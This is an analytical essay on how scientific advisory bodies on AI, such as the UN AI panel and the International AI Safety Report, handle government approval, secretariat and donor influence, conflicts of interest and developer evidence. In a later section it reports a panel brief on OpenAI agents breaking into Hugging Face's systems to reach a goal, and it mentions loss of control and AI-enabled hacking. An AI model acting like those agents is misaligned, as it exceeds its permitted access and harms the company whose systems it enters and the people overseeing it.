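Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the work on international cooperation, complained to the working group's co-chairs, who replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that he had raised "relevant and important questions". The journal *Science* asked whether the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, answered "no" in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*. He regretted that governments had not agreed on more, particularly about how well past climate policies had worked, but maintained that the text was firmly based on the science. That is a good answer to a charge of inaccuracy but a weaker one to a charge of omission,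 since a minister could have read the whole summary, found nothing false in it, and still learned little about whether earlier treaties had succeeded.

An equally unwelcome finding survived government approval in Stockholm seven months earlier. Working Group I had concluded that warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, which implies a fixed "budget" for any temperature limit. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2021) reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that objected. One complaint was that a figure focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of trouble and made sure that each sentence had solid support. Governments approved the passage last, and by Mach and colleagues' count the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

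### Does approval weaken findings or commit governments to them?

Critics of approval point out that governments influence the text long before the final session. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022 and also draws on earlier research, reports in *Governmental Approval* that some delegates have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" as early as the outline. IPCC authors learn from governments' written comments which statements will be disputed, and some censor themselves. Other researchers she cites argue that the summaries are abstract and global, and avoid naming the sectors or countries responsible. On this view, government influence has removed some of the policy relevance that governments asked for.

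Defenders of approval reply that it partly commits governments to a finding, and campaigners now cite the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) describes the authors present as the judges of whether a change fits the full report, so they can refuse errors. They can also resist changes on other grounds. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

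But the same summary lost an entire box on the UN climate convention's central aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Authors usually cannot stop accurate material from being removed, although they can refuse to include false statements.

A government can approve a report's summary without fully committing to the report. In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the meeting's record state that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate summit later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

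Government approval appears to add weight to findings about the physical world but to put findings that compare countries at risk. Many findings about AI make such comparisons. The UN AI panel's executive summary, for instance, gives the American and Chinese shares of the world's largest AI computing clusters. Delegates at an approval session would have had much the same reasons to object to those figures as delegates in Berlin had to object to the emissions graphs.

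Governments can also fail to approve anything. In October 2025 they met in Nairobi to agree the summary of the *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme's main assessment. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, while others disputed passages on gender, conflict and subsidies, according to eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*. The meeting ended without an agreed summary, for the first time since the series began in 1997. The programme published the full report of more than 1,200 pages in December anyway. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that governments meeting that month could not agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions. They did not mention it in their decision on the programme's strategy, though ministers welcomed its launch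 in a declaration. The report therefore kept the scientists' text intact but lost some of its official standing.

### Can anyone instruct the UN panel's members?

The UN AI panel does not hold these sessions because its findings need no approval from governments or the UN. Its members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A 1946 convention also makes experts on mission immune from lawsuits over what they say or write in their work, at least in countries that have joined it.

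This immunity can protect experts from lawsuits. In the 1990s companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for defamation after he criticised the country's courts in an interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune. An AI company that sued a panel member over a critical finding would face the same obstacle. But legal protection can come slowly. In 1987 the Romanian government stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a UN human rights expert, from travelling to Geneva to present his work, and the court confirmed only in December 1989 that the convention protected him. No convention prevents a ministry from turning down a member's next research grant.

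Governments have several indirect ways to influence the panel. They appointed its members, and the UN General Assembly's resolution does not mention second terms, so a member who wants one would presumably need a new recommendation from the Secretary-General and another vote. This gives members who hope to stay on some reason not to offend governments.

The resolution provides for staff support only "within existing resources". UN offices may lend the panel their existing staff, but the Assembly gave it no new money, so it relies on donors for much of the rest. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, doubted that the panel could be financially secure or independent, because the UN depends on money from its member states, above all the United States. Lacking a separate budget also protects the panel slightly, because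 a hostile government has no budget line to cut and would have to withhold money from the UN as a whole, which would hurt many other programmes.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel has to report on a political calendar it does not control. The General Assembly attached the Global Dialogue to existing UN conferences, so the panel has only ten months between its preliminary report and its first full one. The schedule probably threatens the report's thoroughness more than its honesty, because governments cannot use it to postpone an awkward finding and the panel can publish a brief whenever it likes.

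The review of the mandate could have a more direct effect, because the Assembly may consider the panel's future soon after its first full report appears. Panel members will know that the governments reading the report may also be deciding whether the panel continues.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not written cautiously so far. It named OpenAI in the title of its September 2026 brief on loss of control and stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel had little support to lose from the American government, which might have been expected to mind but had already voted against appointing the panel's members. Publishing a finding that embarrassed one of its supporters or donors would be a harder test of its independence.

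### Who runs the UN panel's secretariat?

Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They wanted to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI, which meet in an inter-agency group. Those bodies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to enlarge their own roles, and a secretariat run by one of them might use the panel to seek money and a larger role for itself. Yet the United Nations states that the digital office and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinate the secretariat.

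Both accounts can be correct. In the resolution, governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange support from across the UN system, including the inter-agency group, but they did not rule out a coordinating role for the digital office. The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine, including Gill, come from the digital office and hold all the posts in coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from five other UN bodies, and three people from the United Nations University help to edit and draft. The staff therefore come from across the UN system, as governments wanted, but the digital office, which governments had doubts about, manages the work. UNIN also lists the digital office as the UN entity for the panel's brief on capacity-building.

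The three people who help with drafting have the most sensitive jobs, and they answer to three different bodies:

- On the content and language of the text, they report to the panel.
- On deadlines and coordination, they follow the secretariat's requirements, and they have to share what they produce with it.
- On administrative matters, they report to the United Nations University.

An official in the digital office could read a draft before publication and ask a drafter to soften a sentence about a country that gives money to the UN. The drafter can answer that only the panel decides on content, but may also want another UN contract next year. The arrangement is still much better than having the drafters report to the digital office on everything, and there is no sign that anyone has abused it. It would be stronger if the co-chairs had to agree before any drafter was hired or dismissed.

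Tucker and colleagues want the scientific work clearly separated from the secretariat, because the digital office has policy goals of its own. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the science, but lets it give "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, which is more than governments had wanted. Publishing the secretariat's comments on drafts would let outsiders see whether this support amounts to directing the science.

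### How much does the Safety Report depend on Britain?

The UK government chose the Safety Report's chair and owned the copyright in the interim report and the first full edition. It did not state in its 2024 rules who pays for the work, but it employs part of the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, so it pays at least those staff.

Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat's staff advise the chair on which writers to choose and on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. The process is meant to be open, but "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". A British official in the secretariat therefore has several chances to make suggestions that outsiders never hear about.

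The main safeguard is that the chair has the final say. If an official asked for gentler treatment of a British company, Bengio could refuse without consulting anyone. He also has a career outside the British government, so he could resign in public with little harm to himself, which would considerably embarrass the government. But the government chose him, and the 2024 rules contain no procedure for choosing his successor. If it disliked his reports, it could wait for him to leave and then appoint someone more accommodating.

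Outsiders cannot easily judge Britain's influence as host of the Safety Report. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. A year later the report's second edition also left out bias. Bengio has given other reasons for narrowing the report. There is no evidence that British officials asked for the change, but outsiders cannot check because the secretariat's advice to the chair is not public.

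Sharing the secretariat with Mila already makes the Safety Report less dependent on Britain, since some experienced staff would remain if the British government withdrew. A joint fund from several governments would reduce that dependence further and make the report harder to dismiss as a British project.

### Does advice need a channel to governments?

Oweke argues that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can produce findings that policymakers have no use for. Developing countries wanted the UN AI panel to have a loose link through which governments could give guidance on administration and governance, but developed countries opposed it.

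The IPCC's history helps to explain why developing countries wanted a formal channel for governments. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries in the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. Developing countries can use approval sessions to challenge how scientists from richer countries have framed a problem. A government whose experts write much of the text needs a formal channel less. However, the EU and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions in the Sixth Assessment's working group sessions, India 15% and Saudi Arabia 11%, so a channel for governments would not automatically help the smallest countries.

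Negotiators had other models to consider. The first draft of the resolution, quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC, 2025), gave the panel separate expert and advisory committees and had the Secretary-General appoint the expert committee's chairs. The second revision, which the UN also issued in 2025, had a single panel whose members elected their own co-chairs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The footnotes would show readers any objection while leaving the finding in place. Governments instead agreed to the regular meetings with the co-chairs, which give them no power over the text.

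Past cases support Oweke's warning about isolation, but they do not suggest that governments need control over the text. Countries largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions they had not asked. The ozone panels have probably had more influence than any other body discussed here, and governments ask them questions but do not edit the answers. Governments had a say over every line of the summary of the *Global Environment Outlook*, and they used it to block the summary's publication. When developing countries asked the UN AI panel for help building their own capacity, they received a brief on the subject within months, though they had no power to change its text.

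One drawback of the UN panel's design is that no government has agreed to any of the report's text, so a diplomat at the 2027 consultations on AI governance can reject a finding without contradicting anything her government has approved.

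## How are company and donor interests kept out?

A company can influence a report without seeing a draft by employing one of the experts, paying for that expert's research, giving money to the advisory body, or supplying the evidence. Suppose an advisory body concludes that a new AI model is safe for use in schools. One author may own shares in the developer, a foundation that invested in the developer may have paid for the authors' meetings, and the developer may have run the only large safety test. If the author declares the shares, readers still don't learn about the other two problems.

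### What happens to a declaration of interests?

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could bias an expert's judgement. Most advisory bodies ask experts to declare such interests, but they differ in who reads the declarations and what happens next. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares the UN AI panel with three older bodies: the World Health Organization (WHO), the IPCC and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU.

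| Body | Who sees the declaration | Who judges it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Everyone, through a searchable online list | EMA staff, under published rules | Exclusion from a committee, a discussion or a vote |
| WHO | WHO staff see the form; the meeting and the report's readers get a summary | WHO staff | Full participation, exclusion from part of a meeting, or total exclusion |
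| IPCC | Only the people who review it | A committee for bureau members; the working groups' bureaus for authors | The expert resolves the conflict or cannot serve, with rare exceptions |
| UN AI panel | Whoever handles the nomination; after that, not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The EMA has the most detailed rules. Its experts list their jobs, consultancies, shares and research grants, and the agency grades each expert by how direct those interests are. People who currently work for a drug company or own shares in one cannot sit on its committees, and those with weaker or older ties may have to miss particular discussions or votes. If an expert conceals an interest, the agency can remove them and re-examine the advice. The system still fails occasionally. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a drug for alcohol dependence, partly because the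 agency had consulted an expert with ties to a rival product.

WHO asks experts to declare their interests before they take part in a meeting. The form covers the previous four years and includes the interests of close relatives. WHO does not normally publish the forms, but it summarises relevant interests in its reports and announces the members of guideline-writing groups in advance so that the public can comment. It had learned the risks of secrecy from the 2009 influenza pandemic, when it withheld the names of the committee members advising it on the emergency. In 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind WHO's earlier influenza guidance. An independent review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but the secrecy had already damaged trust in them.

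The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after outside reviewers pointed out that it had none. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, so a scientist who has campaigned for a carbon tax can serve if she gains nothing personally from one. Disclosure forms stay confidential, but if the IPCC decides that it can't do without an expert whose conflict is unresolved, it must disclose the conflict and explain the decision. People who work in the industry concerned are not automatically barred. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil, for example, was a lead author of the special report on 1.5°C of warming.

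The UN General Assembly requires candidates for the UN AI panel to disclose "all conflicts of interest" when they are nominated, and appointed members to keep disclosing them. As written, this requirement is as broad as any of the other rules, but the resolution doesn't name anyone to judge the disclosures, require the UN to publish them, or attach consequences to them. The UN's general rules for experts on mission also forbid members to use their position for private gain. Those rules would cover a member who traded shares based on an unpublished draft, but they don't settle whether a member who owns shares may help write the draft.

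The four bodies would therefore respond very differently to a member with a large shareholding in a company whose model is under discussion. The EMA would not let her on the committee. WHO could send her out of the room for that item and tell readers why. The IPCC would privately ask her to sell the shares or give up her place. The UN AI panel would require her to disclose the shares and leave her colleagues to decide what to do.

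At the United Nations briefing in June 2026, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa answered that members keep their disclosures up to date, that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents, and that members discuss any concern about undue influence openly among themselves. These precautions help against a company that wants an early look at a draft. They are weaker against a member's own interests, because the colleagues who judge a conflict need that member's cooperation to finish the report.

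Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish an itemised declaration for every member and to set up a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Publishing declarations would be easy. The European Commission already does so for members of the AI Act's panel, including Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. The UN panel's July report contained none. The panel could staff the committee with two or three outsiders who have experience of such rules, since 40 people who work together every week are badly placed to judge one another's conflicts.

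Some experts will refuse to serve if the panel publishes their investments, and a scientist in a country with a harsh government may have good reasons to keep a foreign grant private. The panel could reduce these problems by publishing the type of interest and the company's name but not the amount, and by letting the outsiders approve exceptions.

Some critics doubt that such rules can work in AI. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that AI providers have spent heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission cannot "actively manage" conflicts on the AI Act's panel. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) urged the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Conflicts also matter legally,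 because an AI company that loses a decision could challenge it in court by pointing to a biased expert, as the maker of the alcohol drug did.

ICCL is right that a declaration misses much of this influence. A professor with no company grant may rely on a company's computers and hope that it will hire her students. But the drug industry also pays for much of the research in its field, and the EMA still finds experts it can use. A strict rule against any past or indirect link would exclude many people who understand the most advanced models. A rule against current jobs, shares and consultancies would remove the clearest conflicts and leave a reasonable number of candidates.

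### The UN panel's company employees and donors

Oweke counts four members of the UN AI panel whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. They include Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that works on health, sustainability and humanitarian problems, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Oweke questions whether the panel can keep out undue influence while they serve on it, because employees have accused some of the companies of suppressing unfavourable research.

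The count does not include people who work for companies elsewhere. For example, Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists a page about the latest GigaChat release among its references. The count also does not measure influence. Four people can't outvote the other 36, but members chose their own working groups, and the panel has not published who joined which. If it did, readers could check whether employees of AI developers had worked on the passages about their employers' products.

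Donors partly fund the panel. Its July report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The report does not give the amounts or any conditions, or separate cash from help in kind, so readers can't tell whether Spain gave money or the use of a building for the panel's meeting in Madrid. The General Assembly's resolution requires donors' contributions to be "made public", which could mean publishing only the donors' names. It also invites companies to contribute, so an AI developer could legally become a donor.

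The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, one of the companies the panel assesses, according to a *Guardian* notice quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The notice does not give the size of the holding. If the network still owns the shares, it could gain from findings that favour Anthropic or harm its competitors. The panel's September 2026 brief criticised OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so that criticism does not prove that the panel is independent of all its donors' interests. But there is no evidence that the network asked for the brief or saw it in advance.

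Four days after the brief appeared, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the panel has "close ties" to donors who helped finance the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That could mean that the UN admitted a breach of its rules or, far less seriously, that some people connected with the panel have interests that need managing. Neither admission would show that a donor had changed a finding.

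Some ties were public long before the investigation. The Omidyar Network invested in Rappler, the news site that Ressa co-founded, in 2015, and gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018. An investment that ended eight years before the panel existed is not improper. But if the panel had published its members' interests and its donors' contributions together, readers could have judged such links without needing a newspaper to find them.

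Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence of capture. They propose that the panel disclose the amount and conditions of every donation, and that donors pay into a common fund instead of supporting particular activities. This makes it harder for a donor to reward or punish a particular brief. IPBES similarly accepts money from companies and foundations only if they attach no conditions that would steer its work. But a fund with four donors is still vulnerable if one of them leaves, so the UN also needs more donors. When a journalist asked how a UN short of money would support the panel, Guterres said there would be "a lot of possibilities" for funding (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). If these include money from AI companies, the panel would be wise to refuse it.

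Basic disclosure takes little effort. Tech Policy Press, which published the critics' article, disclosed in one sentence at the end that it too has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### Should people from AI companies take part?

People inside AI companies know things that never appear in a paper, such as which safeguards failed before release, how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and which public tests their colleagues no longer take seriously. An outside expert might praise a safeguard because of a published test, while an engineer at the company knows that most business customers turn it off. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* describes a split between those who control the technology and those who set the rules, and calls for better ways to involve companies. It adds that there is no unified "private sector". The developer of a leading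 model and a small company that adapts free models for clinics will know different things and want different rules, so an advisory body should hear from both.

However, giving a company employee a seat on a panel gives the panel only part of this knowledge. A Google employee may serve in a personal capacity but normally still owes Google a duty of confidentiality. She can explain in general how companies train and test models and warn colleagues that a published claim looks naive. She usually can't reveal an unpublished test result unless Google agrees. If it does, she can present the result as a witness, without a vote on what the panel concludes from it.

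Other bodies use experts with conflicts of interest but limit their power. The EMA can hear them as expert witnesses, who answer questions but do not take part in the decision. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, can invite people with important knowledge and a conflict as "invited specialists". They may contribute to its meetings, but they can't chair the group, write the text on the cancer data or help decide whether a substance causes cancer.

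An advisory body can also let companies review its drafts, as the Safety Report does with the large AI companies. A company reviewer can correct a mistaken description of how a model works, and the writers can ignore a request to sound more positive. To make this credible, the body should publish the companies' comments and the writers' replies, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell a factual correction from successful lobbying.

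A third option is to give industry experts full membership but limit their number. The limit has to suit the size of the group. If each of the UN AI panel's 40 members joined only one of seven groups, each group would have about six members, and a limit of three industry experts per group would let them make up half of it. The General Assembly's limit of two members per employer stops one company from dominating the panel but would allow 20 companies to fill all 40 seats.

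The rules of the AI Act's panel bar current company employees because experts should be "independent from any provider" of AI systems or models (European Union, 2025, preamble). That is sensible for a panel that may help to start an investigation of one of those providers. The UN panel has no such role, so it has less reason to ban company employees. But it could get most of what they know through review and testimony, and giving them a vote would add little and give others a reason to doubt the result. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers studies by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflicts of interest can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

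### How should experts weigh developers' evidence?

Even a panel with no company employees and no private donors would have to rely on evidence from AI developers. Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN AI panel for using company test scores without explaining how it corrects for their source. The panel could hardly work without these scores, but it could treat them differently depending on the claim they are used to support.

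A developer is often the best source for simple facts about its products, such as a release date or the languages in a model's training data. It is a weaker source for how well its safeguards work, because it gains from a good result. The hardest cases are events only the developer could observe. The UN AI panel's references include a 2025 report in which Anthropic describes how it disrupted a spying campaign that used its AI to break into computer systems. Outsiders could not examine in full Anthropic's records of what its models did. Omitting the report would deprive policymakers of important evidence, so an assessment should include it and state in both the text and a footnote that the account comes from the company.

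Medical research suggests that careful reading alone can't remove the bias. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Industry-funded studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions, although they looked no worse than the others on most standard measures of quality. Possible reasons include comparing a product with a weak competitor and not publishing bad results. An AI developer can similarly test its model on twelve benchmarks and report only the best seven results. Writers should therefore ask which tests a company ran as well as what it found.

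Independent replication is the best check. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the research group Epoch AI had written with OpenAI's money. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April, the model scored about 10%. The comparison was not exact, because OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model, more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems. Later models soon scored far higher than both figures. But an assessment published in early 2025 should have told readers who had paid for the test and who had run it.

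A report that waited for replication would miss many of the newest findings. Writers could instead print a company's figure with a label such as "developer's own result, not yet repeated", then update the label when somebody else has run the test. They could also give unrepeated company results less weight when they set a confidence level. If three companies report that their safeguards block most attacks and the only outside test finds that they don't, the outside test should usually count for more.

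Experts also have to separate the facts of an incident from their interpretation. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the panel of treating a company's failure as a technical mystery in its brief on the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The critics argue that anyone should expect this of software with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They particularly object to the panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. In their view, the text that agents produce is only plausible output and shows nothing about intentions.

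The brief is less one-sided than this suggests. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. It also discusses making companies pay for the harm they cause, though it warns that causation and reasonable care would be hard to prove. To judge whether OpenAI took reasonable care, a regulator also needs to know why the agents behaved as they did. But the critics are right that how the behaviour is described affects who seems responsible. The panel could have avoided much of the dispute by separately setting out what the agents did according to the logs, how researchers interpret it, and what OpenAI's staff had decided beforehand.

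An independent reviewer needs access to the models and records to check such accounts properly. The UN AI panel has no power to demand access and may assess only existing research, so it depends on government institutes and outside testers. The panel describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic". Companies also attach conditions to access. Epoch AI, for example, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role in FrontierMath until around the time of the o3 announcement. Testers should therefore insist on the right to publish their methods, their results and a list of what they were not allowed to examine. The developer could ask them to remove trade secrets or dangerous details, as long as readers learn that something is missing.

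The panel can still question companies and invite them to send evidence. If it published the questions and answers, and named the companies that declined to reply, governments with stronger powers would know what to ask for next.

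## Should one body do everything, or several?

Two international bodies now assess the science of AI every year, but most early proposals were for a single body. After France and Canada announced a panel in December 2018, United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* compared AI to climate change, another complex and uncertain subject, and argued that such a panel could give governments a shared base of facts. France and Canada then dropped the panel in favour of the Global Partnership on AI.

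In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Bengio, revived the idea in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposing a Commission on Frontier AI. Its experts would assess the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems, while separate institutions would set safety standards, widen access to AI and do safety research. They feared that experts would disagree more as AI spread. They also thought that governments might have to act on some dangers before any harm occurred, which is difficult without agreement on where the technology is heading.

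Governments from every region would sit on the commission's decision-making bodies and scientists would dominate its working groups, with a clear buffer between the two. Because little research existed, the commission would also hold workshops, publish research agendas and write a common framework of concepts.

Ho and colleagues were not sure that their design would work. AI has no discipline as well established as climate science, so governments could more easily nominate convenient experts, and a commission with broad political membership might never reach a scientific consensus. They suggested that nimbler, less official panels might suit such a fast-moving subject. Less than four months later, governments at Bletchley commissioned the Safety Report, which fits that description well.

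A few days before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) had suggested a narrower body. The group behind it included Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, who both ran AI companies, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Their panel would cover only safety and security and have no power to regulate. It would protect trade secrets so that companies would be willing to share detailed information, and it would have stable funding. The Safety Report has a similar scope and also has no regulatory power, but it mostly synthesises published research and depends on a willing host.

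### Two reports at different speeds

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on what should follow the Safety Report's first mandate. The resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), concludes that no single process can meet all the demands on it. A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits, but a broad report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. The newest evidence includes company data and papers that have not been peer reviewed, which traditional official assessments rarely use. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to draft, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the text.

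Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad assessment modelled on the IPCC's, which governments and scientists would work on together over several years. Independent academics would write a separate report, at least once a year, on risks from the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse its list of questions but could not edit the answers.

The UN would formally request the yearly report for use in its own work. The two processes could share some advisers and staff, but they would need to stay partly separate. If the yearly report had to wait for the UN, it would lose its speed. If it were the UN's only source on advanced AI, countries that had played no part in writing it might reject both the report and the UN's work. Formal links are not essential, though. The British government commissioned the 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change,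 and UN bodies drew on it because it was good.

The yearly report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues provisionally rated three candidates on competence, independence, global inclusiveness and robustness to political or commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak | New, and limited to a small group of mostly rich, friendly countries |
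| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Needs consensus among 38 members, and China could hardly join as an equal |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Often raises money project by project, and may carry less weight with companies |

None of the three took over the report, and the British government also commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The paper's high rating of the safety institutes for robustness now seems too high as well, because within a year of its publication Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

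At the UN, governments did almost the opposite of what the paper recommended. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the content on risks and lack the political support that comes from involving governments. The UN AI panel is close to such a process, and so far the warning about diluted content has proved wrong. The panel's main message in July 2026 was that safeguards are falling behind, and it devoted its first brief to loss of control. The warning about political support was more accurate, since no government has endorsed the panel's text.

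### One UN body with a council of states

Robert Trager of Oxford helped to write both the 2023 commission proposal and the Carnegie paper. In April 2025, with UN negotiators already discussing a first draft of the resolution, he and two colleagues tried to fit speed and political backing into one body. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, set out a yearly cycle that would work as follows:

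1. The General Assembly elects 40 countries to an Advisory Council for three years. Each region might get three or four seats, with the rest open to all, and by custom the council would include the leading AI countries.
2. The UN's digital office screens candidates for an Expert Committee and excludes anyone who works for a government or company or earns substantial fees from one. The Secretary-General proposes 15 to 20 people, and the council approves the list.
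3. The committee appoints four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts, on capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Up to three people in each group may have ties to industry.
4. Each group publishes a report and then an update six months later. It can also issue extra reports on urgent subjects.
5. The committee combines this work into an annual report that includes every credible position. Separate councils for companies and civil society comment on the draft, and either can add a footnote if its members are unanimous.
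6. The Advisory Council reviews the report. Any country can add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording takes a two-thirds majority. So does approving the report, if the council cannot reach consensus.
7. The panel publishes the report in time for the Global Dialogue.

Suppose the experts write that users can easily remove the safeguards from AI models that anyone can download. A country whose companies release such models wants to delete "easily". If all 40 council members vote, it needs 26 others to vote with it. If only 12 do, the sentence stays and the country's objection goes in a footnote. At an IPCC session, the same delegation could delay approval of the sentence until the others agreed to a compromise.

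The footnotes would also commit governments to some extent, because a country that objects to one sentence but approves the report has accepted the rest. A weakness of the voting rule is that fourteen countries voting together could deny approval to the whole report, even though they could not change a word of it by themselves. The council could avoid this by publishing the experts' text, with the objections attached, whenever a vote on approval failed.

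Governments kept some of these ideas, including the Secretary-General's list and a report timed for the Dialogue, but dropped the council of states. Dropping the council spared the UN AI panel a yearly round of negotiation, but it also removed the step at which governments would have accepted most of the text.

Morse and colleagues also proposed that the British safety institute, which had organised the Safety Report, supply the vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks. This would have kept the two efforts consistent and made it easier to merge them later. The institute has no such role on the UN AI panel, so the main link between the panel and the report is Bengio.

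### A conference that measures agreement

Researchers could also organise a consensus themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who contributed to the 2025 Safety Report, calls that report the best synthesis of evidence available. But it mainly describes what researchers have found and where they already agree, and nobody brings researchers together to work through their disagreements.

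Laws sometimes assume an agreement among researchers that does not exist. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether laws should use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models to cover.

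Bommasani suggested three inexpensive trials. A working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS could invite papers that survey scientists' views or explain why studies conflict. It could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference.

Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that the proposed questions are technical. He answers those who think AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

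The conference would be poorly suited to judging some subjects. Most of its participants are not economists or child psychologists, and it depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which employ many of the attendees. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with these ties to industry. The drug regulators' experience suggests that such rules need staff to enforce them, but peer reviewers at a conference are volunteers.

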